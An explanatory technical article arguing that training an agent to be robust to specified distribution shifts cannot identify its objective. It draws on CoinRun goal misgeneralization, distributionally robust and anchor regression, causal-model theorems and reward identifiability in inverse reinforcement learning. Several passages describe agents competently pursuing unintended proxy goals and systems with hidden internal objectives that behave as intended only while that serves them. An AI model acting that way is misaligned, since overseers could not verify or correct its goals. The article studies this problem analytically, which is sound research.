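# Why robustness to specified shifts cannot pin down a learned agent's objective

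## What does it mean to train an agent to be robust to a set of shifts?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated warehouse. Its designers write a rule that scores its behavior, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent until its scores are high. Designers can seldom show an agent everything it will meet later, so they often list some changes in advance, such as new floor plans or poor lighting, and train it to do well under all of them. Whether an agent that does well has also learned the goal its designers intended is a separate question.

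The video game CoinRun shows the gap. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

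### Policies, returns and proxy goals

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each situation, it gives the probability of each possible move. A reward function gives a number to each step of behavior, here 10 for the step on which the agent touches the coin and 0 for every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ under a reward function $R$ as

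$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the quickest safe route earns the coin's reward at step 50. The best possible return is then $10\times0.99^{50}$, or about 6.1. An agent that runs past the coin gets 0, so its regret is about 6.1. If a wall seals off the coin, every agent gets 0, so this agent's regret is 0. A low return can therefore come from a hard level or a bad policy, but high regret can only come from a bad policy.

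Here, a level is one fully specified environment, with its walls, enemies and coin in place. The training distribution is how often each level appears in training, and the deployment distribution is how often it appears in later use. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level in training, but it can be anywhere in the test levels, which stand in for deployment. A specified shift is a change in distribution that the designers named and prepared for before deployment.

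"Reach the end of the level" is a proxy goal, meaning an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended one in training, but not everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this precisely for individual levels. A level fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It distinguishes them by a margin $C$ if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than $C$. The definition uses "at least one" because policies that tie on the proxy can differ in intended return. Suppose a mouse is meant to fetch cheese but has learned to head for a corner of its maze. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on only one of them, both routes are optimal for the proxy, but the mouse gets the cheese on only one. A distinguishing level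 therefore gives training a chance to penalize the wrong goal, but may not penalize every policy that serves it.

The CoinRun agent shows goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the competence with an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When the expert was replaced with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that partner, even as it kept incurring penalties. Correct feedback separates goal misgeneralization from cases where a badly written reward function rewards behavior that the designers dislike. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past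 the coin earns nothing under the same reward function used in training.

Formal definitions differ in how they establish that the agent is pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path through the new level is more probable for a reward-seeking agent, averaged over many candidate rewards, than for a mechanical policy that optimizes nothing. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little further tuning. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the failure in terms of shifts. Their agent acts optimally for the training objective under every distribution in the training set, but under new distributions it acts optimally for some other objective and very badly for the original one. This definition is the most useful for studying robustness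 because it assumes that the designers fully succeeded on everything they trained for.

### Two senses of "the agent's objective"

The training reward is the easiest objective to identify because the designers wrote it down, but strictly speaking it is not the agent's objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training has finished, the learned system's actions no longer depend on the criterion that selected it. Whatever steers the CoinRun agent after training is in the network. When people speak of "the agent's objective", they may mean either of two other things.

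A behavioral objective is a reward function that the agent acts as if it were maximizing, over a stated range of situations. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the agent's observed behavior. They note that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective by this definition, namely to behave like a bottle cap. Attributing a behavioral objective therefore requires very little, and which one we attribute depends heavily on the range of situations. Over CoinRun's training levels, "touch the coin" and "reach the end" describe a successful agent equally well. Over levels with scattered coins, only "reach the end" does of the two, but Langosco and colleagues mention "go to a tall, left-facing wall" as another candidate.

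An internal objective is a representation inside the network that causes it to favor some outcomes over others. The clearest cases are agents that plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one such agent, PlaNet, which learns one model of how its world changes and another of how much reward each state brings. Before acting, it simulates many sequences of moves with the first model and scores them with the second. If the reward model has come to represent some desirable outcome, Ngo and colleagues count that outcome as an internally represented goal. The CoinRun agents have no built-in planner, but a single network might still represent outcomes and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. Ngo and colleagues treat the extent to which existing networks do this as an open question. Hubinger and colleagues use a narrower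 notion, the "mesa-objective", which exists only where the network itself searches over options.

An agent can have an objective in one sense without having it in the other. A CoinRun agent might contain little more than the rule "go right, and jump when something is in the way". It would then have the behavioral objective of reaching the end, but no internal representation of the end. A system with an unwanted internal objective could also behave exactly as intended for as long as good behavior served that objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this possibility as a reason not to rely on behavioral monitoring alone.

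Animal psychologists have a test for the first kind of gap. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes an experimenter moving the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat needs very little training before it stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence that it represents a goal and is not just following a habit. Moving the coin is a similar but looser test, since the CoinRun agents got no training with the new positions. The agents ran to the end of the level, which is evidence that the coin is not their goal but doesn't show whether they have a different goal or only a habit of running right.

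Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in the behavioral sense, without requiring any internal representation of a goal. This is a reasonable choice for detecting failures, but we need a further argument to apply a result about behavioral objectives to internal ones.

### The ambiguity set and the worst case

To train for robustness, designers have to decide which distributions they care about and what counts as doing well across them. One standard answer is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the field and call the family of distributions the ambiguity set. Written for an agent, with $\mathcal{P}$ as the ambiguity set and $\ell(\pi,\theta)$ as the loss of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the problem is

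$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[\ell(\pi,\theta)\big].$$

Training an agent to be robust to a set of shifts means looking for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. A policy's worst-case loss is its largest expected loss under any distribution in the set. The loss can be either regret or the negative of the return, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this choice can affect whether a wrong goal survives training.

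Ordinary training minimizes expected loss under one distribution, so it can select a different policy than robust training does. Suppose some CoinRun levels are quiet and others are crowded with enemies. A reckless policy misses the coin in 2% of quiet levels and 40% of crowded ones, while a careful policy misses it in 10% and 15%. If 95% of the training levels are quiet, the reckless policy fails about 4% of the time and the careful one about 10%, so ordinary training selects the reckless policy. If the ambiguity set contains every mixture of quiet and crowded levels, the worst mixture for either policy is all crowded levels. Robust training therefore selects the careful policy, which fails in 15% of those levels rather than 40%.

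Designers can define the set in several ways. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must decide how much stock to buy knowing only the mean and variance of demand. His ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and variance. Many later sets contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data, and as that distance shrinks to zero, the problem becomes ordinary training. A set can also come from a causal model. An intervention replaces the mechanism that sets one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) consider predictors of health outcomes and define the set as the distributions produced by interventions, up to a given strength, on a background variable such as socioeconomic status.

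The guarantee has the same form however the designers draw the set $\mathcal{P}$. If training finds a policy whose worst expected loss over $\mathcal{P}$ is $v$, then the agent's expected loss is at most $v$ under any deployment distribution in $\mathcal{P}$. That may be all anyone needs for an agent that will never leave the set. The formula alone gives no bound for distributions outside $\mathcal{P}$. It also contains no term for the agent's goal. It ranks policies by their losses, so two policies with equal losses throughout the set rank equally, whatever goals they pursue.

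### Three ambiguity sets for CoinRun

Suppose that the designers want the agent to cope with new wall layouts. Their ambiguity set contains distributions over every arrangement of walls, gaps and enemies that the game can generate, with the coin at the far end as before. Compare a policy $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ that heads for the coin with a policy $\pi_{\text{end}}$ that heads for the end of the level. In every one of these levels the coin and the end are in the same place and the two policies make the same moves, so that

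$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\pi_{\text{end}},\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\pi_{\text{coin}},\theta)\big]\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{P}.$$

The two policies' worst cases are then equal too, so DRO gives no reason to prefer either. More layouts would not help. Langosco and colleagues used a generator built to produce diverse layouts, and this diversity alone did not prevent the failure. They trained for average rather than worst-case performance, but that difference doesn't matter when two policies do equally well in every level.

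A set of new colors also fails to separate this pair of goals, because the coin stays at the end of the level even if the designers repaint the walls, the sky and the coin itself. New colors do separate other pairs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well, but a set that included blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would separate them. Repainting CoinRun could likewise separate "touch the coin" from "touch something yellow".

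Only a set with new coin positions separates the coin from the end of the level. In some of its distributions, the coin lies halfway along the level or up on a ledge, and $\pi_{\text{end}}$ misses rewards that $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ collects. This lowers the worst-case reward of $\pi_{\text{end}}$, so DRO selects $\pi_{\text{coin}}$. The size of the set matters little. A single distribution with the coin in mid-level is enough to separate the two policies, which would stay tied across a million layouts that keep the coin at the end.

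Even training with the coin in varied positions does not distinguish between some goals. In the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, touching the coin also ends the episode. An agent whose only goal was to finish each episode alive as fast as possible would go straight to the coin wherever it was, and the designers would not notice a problem until they built a level with another way to finish alive.

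Several goals can be compatible with the training of an agent that does well across its whole ambiguity set, meaning that its behavior in training is optimal for each of them. If these goals call for different behavior outside the set, even unlimited data from the set will not single out one of them, which statisticians call non-identifiability. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek a single object in a maze and then offered them pairs of objects in combinations they had not met. They note that the training objective did not constrain the choice between the two. What an agent does in such a case depends on the inductive bias of its training method, which is the method's tendency to favor some of the solutions that fit the data equally well. A proof that a wrong goal is compatible with training therefore shows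 only that an agent could end up with it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem on ordinary training concerns possibility and does not model inductive bias. Estimating how likely the wrong goal is requires evidence about what training methods actually produce.

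## What does robustness to causal interventions determine?

For some ambiguity sets, statisticians have proved exactly which predictor robust training selects. The best-known results start from a causal model, which gives the mechanism that sets each variable's value. Every distribution in the ambiguity set comes from interventions on some of those variables. These results concern prediction, where designers train a system to estimate a chosen target variable from other variables. Prediction is a simpler task than playing CoinRun, which allows a more exact account of what robustness determines.

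### Predicting from causes and from effects

Suppose that a hospital wants to estimate the level of a drug in a patient's blood, $Y$. It knows the dose, $X_1$, and the reading on a blood meter, $X_2$. All three numbers are differences from an average. The dose has variance 1, and the other two variables follow the equations

$$Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2,$$

where the noises $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent of the dose and of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal parents of a target are the variables that directly determine it. Here the dose is the only causal parent of the blood level, and the meter reading is an effect of it.

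Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest average squared error on the training distribution. Here it predicts $Y$ as $(X_1+X_2)/2$, which misses by $(N_Y-N_2)/2$ and so has an average squared error of 0.5. The causal predictor uses only the causal parents of $Y$, so it predicts $X_1$, misses by $N_Y$, and has an error of 1. As long as the meter works, the hospital should use the least-squares predictor because its error is lower.

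Now suppose that the meter jams at a reading of $v$. This is an intervention on $X_2$ alone, so the dose and the blood level stay as they were. The error of the least-squares predictor becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y-\tfrac{X_1+v}{2}\big)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tfrac{X_1}{2}+N_Y-\tfrac{v}{2}\big)^2\Big]=1.25+\tfrac{v^2}{4},$$

while the error of the causal predictor stays at 1. Least squares does worse even if the meter jams at the average reading, because the reading no longer carries any information about the patient. If it jams at 10, the error is 26.25.

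The general result is an instance of DRO with squared error as the loss:

$$\min_{b}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(Y-X^{\top}b)^2\big],$$

where $X$ is the list of inputs and $b$ the list of weights on them. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, set out two extreme cases for linear causal models. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training distribution, the solution is ordinary least squares. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every intervention, however strong, on the variables other than $Y$, the solution is the set of causal coefficients. For the hospital, that means a weight of 1 on the dose and 0 on the meter.

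*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces part of the explanation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who observed in 1943 that causal relationships stay the same under interventions elsewhere in the system. If no intervention in the set changes the mechanism that produces $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given its causal parents is the same under all of them. The causal predictor therefore has the same error under each intervention.

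The other half is that no other predictor has a worst case as good. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, give a short proof that does not require the mechanism to be linear. It does require the noise in $Y$ to be additive, with mean zero. Fix all the inputs at some list of values $a$. A predictor $f$ then outputs the single number $f(a)$, and $Y$ is the causal prediction $f_{\text{causal}}(a)$ plus noise, so the expected squared error is

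$$\big(f_{\text{causal}}(a)-f(a)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(N_Y).$$

If $f$ differs from the causal predictor at some $a$, an intervention in the set fixes the inputs at $a$, and under that intervention the error of $f$ exceeds the variance of the noise. The causal predictor's error never exceeds that variance, so the causal predictor is the only one with the smallest worst-case error. Bing and colleagues assume that the target causes none of the inputs. In the hospital example, the blood level does cause the meter reading, but fixing the reading removes that effect, so the same argument works.

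### When the causal predictor is the wrong choice

The proof depends on two conditions stated by Bühlmann: the change of environment must not act directly on the target $Y$ or alter the mechanism that links the inputs to $Y$. Suppose instead that kidney disease raises every patient's blood level by $t$, whatever the dose. The causal predictor does not use the meter, so its error rises to $1+t^2$. The least-squares predictor picks up part of the change through the meter, so its error is $0.5+t^2/4$. With $t=2$, the errors are 5 and 1.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they shifted a hidden variable that influenced both the input and the target. The causal coefficient did worse than least squares at every size of shift they plotted.

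Identifying the causal parents is also difficult. Bühlmann reviews invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for them in data from several environments. It tests whether the distribution of $Y$ given each subset of the inputs is the same in all the environments, and keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. At a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, the result contains only causal parents.

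The method may name few parents or none. Suppose the hospital has data from several clinics whose meters differ but whose patients and doses are alike. The distribution of blood levels is then the same in every clinic without conditioning on anything, so the empty subset passes the test and the method names no parents. If the clinics also prescribe different doses, the empty subset fails and the method can identify the dose as a parent. Even with the target fixed, what the data can determine depends on which variables change between environments. Bühlmann reports an application to 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements of ordinary yeast and 1,479 of strains that each had a single gene deleted. The method found only eight significant causal links, of which six matched strong effects in the experiments.

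### Anchor regression and bounded shifts

A hospital whose meters never fail badly should not ignore their readings. Anchor regression, proposed by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, lies between least squares and the causal predictor. It uses an "anchor", a recorded variable that influences the system but is not influenced by it. Suppose half the training data come from a clinic whose meters read one unit too high and half from a clinic whose meters read one unit too low. The clinic, coded as $A=1$ or $A=-1$, can serve as the anchor.

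Write $R_b=Y-X^{\top}b$ for the prediction error under weights $b$. The method splits this error into the part that the anchor explains and the part that it does not, and puts a weight $\gamma$ on the first:

$$\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(R_b-\mathbb{E}[R_b\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[R_b\mid A]^2\big].$$

With $\gamma=1$ the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the solution is least squares. Larger values penalize predictors whose errors differ between clinics. The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is that, for linear models with any weights $b$, the expression equals the worst squared error over a bounded set of shifts. These shifts point in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, and with a single anchor, as here, they can be up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as those movements.

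For the two clinics, the set contains every meter offset of up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ units. The meter's weight is then $1/(2+\gamma)$, and the dose has the remaining weight.

| $\gamma$ | Largest offset in the set | Predictor | Error at offset 0 | Error at offset 2 | Error at offset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $(X_1+X_2)/2$ | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1 | $(2X_1+X_2)/3$ | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
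| 4 | 2 | $(5X_1+X_2)/6$ | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| no upper limit | no limit | $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Least squares now gives the meter less weight because the training data include faulty meters. If the hospital expects offsets of up to 2, the third predictor has the lowest worst-case error, at 0.83. Once offsets reach 4, the causal predictor is better. But its error is 1 when the meters are accurate, which shows how protecting against a very large ambiguity set can increase error in milder conditions.

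The theorem also covers anchors that act directly on the target. The bounded set then includes shifts in $Y$ itself, but the method can no longer identify the causal coefficients. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) connects the approach to K-class estimators, an older family from econometrics, and shows that they too are robust to bounded interventions on variables from outside the system.

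These guarantees cover only shifts in certain directions. If the two clinics differ only in their meters, no value of $\gamma$ protects the hospital against kidney disease. Raising $\gamma$ would make matters worse, because it moves weight away from the meter, the only input that responds to the disease.

### A second target that fits equally well

Each of these results takes the target as given. Suppose that there is a second quantity, the level of the drug in the patient's brain, $Z$. On the hospital's scale it equals the blood level, unless the patient also takes another medicine that keeps some of the drug out of the brain. Let $W$ be 1 for patients who take this medicine and 0 for everyone else, so that

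$$Z=Y-3W.$$

If $W$ is 0 throughout the ambiguity set, then $Z$ and $Y$ are equal in every distribution it contains. Every predictor has the same error for one as for the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(Z-f)^2\big]\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{P}.$$

The same predictor is therefore minimax optimal for both targets, even if the set contains interventions of unlimited strength on the dose and the meter. If a patient takes the second medicine, the predictor $X_1$ still has an error of 1 for the blood level, but its error for the brain level is 10.

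The difference matters more if the system receives $W$ as an input, because it could then learn either $X_1$ or $X_1-3W$. The two formulas give identical answers throughout the set, so robust training cannot distinguish them. With the second medicine, the first formula is right about the blood and the second is right about the brain. This does not contradict the uniqueness proof, which requires interventions on all the inputs. The set never changes $W$, so it does not meet that requirement when $W$ is an input.

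The hospital can rule out the formula $X_1-3W$ by adding patients who take the second medicine and recording their blood levels, because the formula would have an error of 10 on these patients. This works because someone thought of $W$. In practice, "all variables except the target" means all the other variables that the designers included in their model, and a formula that depends on a variable missing from that model can still fit the training data perfectly.

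Even when robustness determines a predictor's outputs, it can leave the predictor's inner workings undetermined. Bing and colleagues consider systems that receive the causal variables in scrambled form, as a camera image mixes the positions of several objects. One part of the system unscrambles the input and another predicts the target. Robustness to interventions on all the underlying variables determines what the two parts compute together, but not what either computes alone, because the first part can apply any reversible transformation to the variables as long as the second part undoes it. Robust predictions are therefore weak evidence about how a network internally represents the world or any goal.

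### What a robust agent must know about its world

An agent's best action depends on how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result doesn't depend on the agent's training or internal structure.

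The agent in the theorem makes one decision after seeing some of the variables in its environment, and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the environment. It has to do well under every "local" intervention on every environment variable. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as fixing the value, adding 2 to it or switching yes to no. The agent must also do well under mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The proof assumes the agent knows which shift has occurred. This knowledge only makes the task easier, so the conclusion also holds for agents that succeed without it.

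The theorem places two conditions on the task. The best policy must depend on the distribution of the environment, because otherwise an agent could memorize one policy and know nothing else. The decision must also have no effect on the environment variables that determine the utility. Labeling an X-ray meets this second condition, but playing CoinRun does not, since each move changes what happens next. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as one in which a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

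Under these conditions, the policies of a perfectly optimal agent contain enough information to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that influence the utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof treats the agent as a measuring instrument. Suppose that an agent bets on whether a patient will recover and earns 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. A researcher wants to find out from its bets how likely recovery is after a certain treatment. Call this chance $p$. If the agent bets on recovery whenever the patient gets the treatment, the researcher learns only that $p$ is above one half. To learn more, she mixes two interventions. With probability $q$ the patient receives the treatment, and otherwise an intervention prevents recovery altogether.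 A bet on recovery now wins with probability $qp$, and a bet against it wins with probability $1-qp$. An optimal agent switches its bet where the two are equal:

$$qp=1-qp,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1}{2q}.$$

If the agent switches at $q=0.625$, then $p$ is 0.8. The researcher repeats the test with the treatment withheld, and this time the agent switches at about 0.833, so an untreated patient recovers with probability 0.6. She has now measured the effect of the treatment without observing any patients. The full proof repeats this step many times, fixing all the variables but one, measuring how the remaining one responds, and working backward from the variables that directly affect the utility. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, and showed that it can recover the causal structure.

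Richens and Everitt excluded agents whose decisions change their environment, mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected the theorem to extend to such agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan took up this case in *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (2025), where "mediation" means that a decision affects the utility through the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues made a related claim in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Both papers, like the original theorem, concern the agent's model of the world.

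### Why the theorem leaves the goal open

The researcher could calculate $p$ only because she knew what the agent was trying to achieve. Suppose the agent instead earned 3 for correctly betting on recovery and 1 for correctly betting against it. It would switch bets where $3qp=1-qp$, so a switch at $q=0.625$ would mean $p$ is 0.4. The same bets therefore fit both an agent that puts the chance of recovery at 80% and values all correct bets equally, and one that puts it at 40% and values correct bets on recovery three times as much as correct bets against it.

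A further test can distinguish these two agents. The researcher forces recovery with probability $r$ and prevents it otherwise, so the agent no longer needs to know anything about the treatment. The first agent switches its bet at $r=1/2$ and the second at $r=1/4$. Interventions can therefore reveal something about an agent's goal as well as its knowledge, at least where the goal depends on variables that the researcher controls. Richens and Everitt do not attempt this in their theorem, which assumes a known utility function and excludes shifts that change it.

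They also prove a converse, which matters more for inferring goals. An agent with an accurate causal model can work out the best policy for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. A model of how treatment affects recovery is equally useful for curing patients and for keeping them in the hospital, so evidence that an agent has learned the model does not show which of these goals it has. Friedl and colleagues point out that the theorem takes the utility as fixed. They use the term goal-environment ambiguity for a training environment in which two goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution.

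An agent with low regret under every intervention does well by the intended utility whatever happens to any variable in the model, so it never acts on a conflicting goal in those situations. But the theorem assumes this low regret, and designers who have trained an agent on a smaller set of interventions cannot take it for granted. Richens and Everitt expect that such an agent will still learn part of the causal model, but the theorem does not limit its regret outside the set.

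Suppose the hospital replaces its predictor with an agent that chooses doses. The hospital wants a certain level of the drug in the blood and trains the agent only on patients who do not take the second medicine. The agent could do perfectly in training while aiming for that level in the brain. If it had learned from other records how the second medicine works, it would raise the dose for patients who take it, and their blood levels would be too high. A more accurate causal model would make the agent better at reaching its target in the brain, even though the hospital wants that level in the blood.

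## How many reward functions explain the same behavior?

The researcher in the betting example could infer the agent's beliefs because she knew what it earned for each bet. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) attempts the opposite inference. An observer who knows how an environment works watches an agent act in it and looks for a reward function that would explain the agent's choices. Engineers use IRL to teach machines tasks that are hard to put into a formula, such as driving, and biologists have used it to study animals.

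Many reward functions usually explain the same behavior, even with unlimited data. So if we define an agent's behavioral objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer, more than one function usually fits the definition.

### Rewards that fit any behavior

Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given policy. In their simplest case, the environment has finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows the whole policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the condition that they found. Label the actions so that the agent takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from each state to each other state, and let $R$ be the list of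 rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0.$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the agent's expected return from each state. The condition therefore requires the agent's chosen action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition. So does any other constant reward if runs have a fixed length, because every state is then equally valuable and no action can lead anywhere better. If the agent could end a run early, a constant positive reward would favor prolonging it. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier papers often used the constant reward to show that IRL has no unique answer.

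Constant rewards are only the simplest case. Any positive multiple of a reward that fits also fits, and so does the sum of any two rewards that fit. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" and proposed two rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates. One favors rewards under which the agent's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, which counts against constant rewards because they make all actions equally good. The other favors small rewards that are zero in most states. Both rules are sensible, but the observer assumes them without support from the agent's behavior.

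*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) traces how later researchers extended this analysis. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) studied a special class of environments. Cao and colleagues (2021) studied agents that act with some randomness and showed that observing an agent in several environments can narrow the set of reward functions that could explain its behavior.

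### Changing the reward without changing the data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what unlimited data of several kinds can reveal about a reward function. They treat each kind of data as a function $f$ of the reward. For example, $f(R)$ might be the set of optimal policies for $R$. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, no amount of that data can distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe this ambiguity by listing the transformations that change a reward but leave the data unchanged. In their setting, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, and $\tau(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state.

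Potential shaping attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with 0 for states that end the run, and changes the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The new reward adds a state's $\Phi$, discounted by one step, when the agent enters the state, and subtracts $\Phi$ when the agent leaves. Over a whole run these terms cancel, except for the starting state's $\Phi$, which the agent cannot influence. Suppose a coin worth 10 lies two steps away, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 5 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere. The original rewards for the two steps are 0 and 10, and the new ones are 4.5 and 5. The return is 9 in both cases. Walking back and forth earns nothing extra, because turning back at the halfway point gives a reward of $-5$, and $4.5-0.9\times5=0$. The two rewards rank all policies in the same order, even though the new one looks like a reward for making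 progress and the original looks like a reward for getting the coin.

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big].$$

Changing the reward for a fair coin toss from 5 for either side to 10 for heads and 0 for tails leaves the average reward at 5. The reward for an outcome that never happens can take any value, because it has no weight in the average.

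An optimality-preserving transformation keeps the best actions best and may change almost everything else. It requires a function $\Psi$, with one number for each state, such that

$$\Psi(s)\ge\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[\gamma\Psi(S')+R_2(s,a,S')\big]\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action under $R_1$. Here $\Psi(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ under the new reward. The old optimal actions achieve this return, and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. Suppose that an agent makes one choice, between a coin worth 10, a gem worth 5 and nothing at all. A reward that gives 10 for the coin, 9 for nothing and $-100$ for the gem has the same optimal action, although it turns the gem from a second prize into a disaster.

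Masking lets the reward vary freely over some set $\mathcal{X}$ of transitions, where a transition is one step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$:

$$R_1(s,a,s')=R_2(s,a,s')\quad\text{for all }(s,a,s')\notin\mathcal{X}.$$

The most important case is a mask of unreachable transitions, which no run can include. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the agent can never touch a coin in mid-level, so a mask can set the reward for doing so to any number.

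### What each kind of data leaves open

The Q-function gives the expected return of taking each action in each state and following a given policy afterward. An observer who knew it exactly would know the reward up to S'-redistribution. In practice, observers see actions, and what they can infer depends on the behavioral model, which is the rule by which the agent turns rewards into actions.

Many IRL methods assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones:

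$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta A_\star(s,a)\big).$$

The advantage $A_\star(s,a)$ is the expected return of action $a$ minus that of the best action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterward, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses well. We can infer how much return a mistake loses from how often the agent makes it. If $\beta$ is 1 and the agent chooses between two actions, taking one 88% of the time and the other 12%, their expected returns differ by about 2, because $0.88/0.12$ is close to $e^2$. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. They prove the same for maximal causal entropy policies, which maximize the return plus a bonus for randomness.

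An optimal agent makes no mistakes, so its behavior shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. Learning even this much requires assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, the zero reward fits every policy again, because the actions the agent never takes might be just as good as those it takes. If the assumption is wrong, the observer may infer a reward under which some good actions look suboptimal, but no bad actions will look optimal.

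| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that the observer cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Q-function | S'-redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy policy | S'-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Runs of an agent with such a policy | The same, and masks of unreachable transitions |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations |
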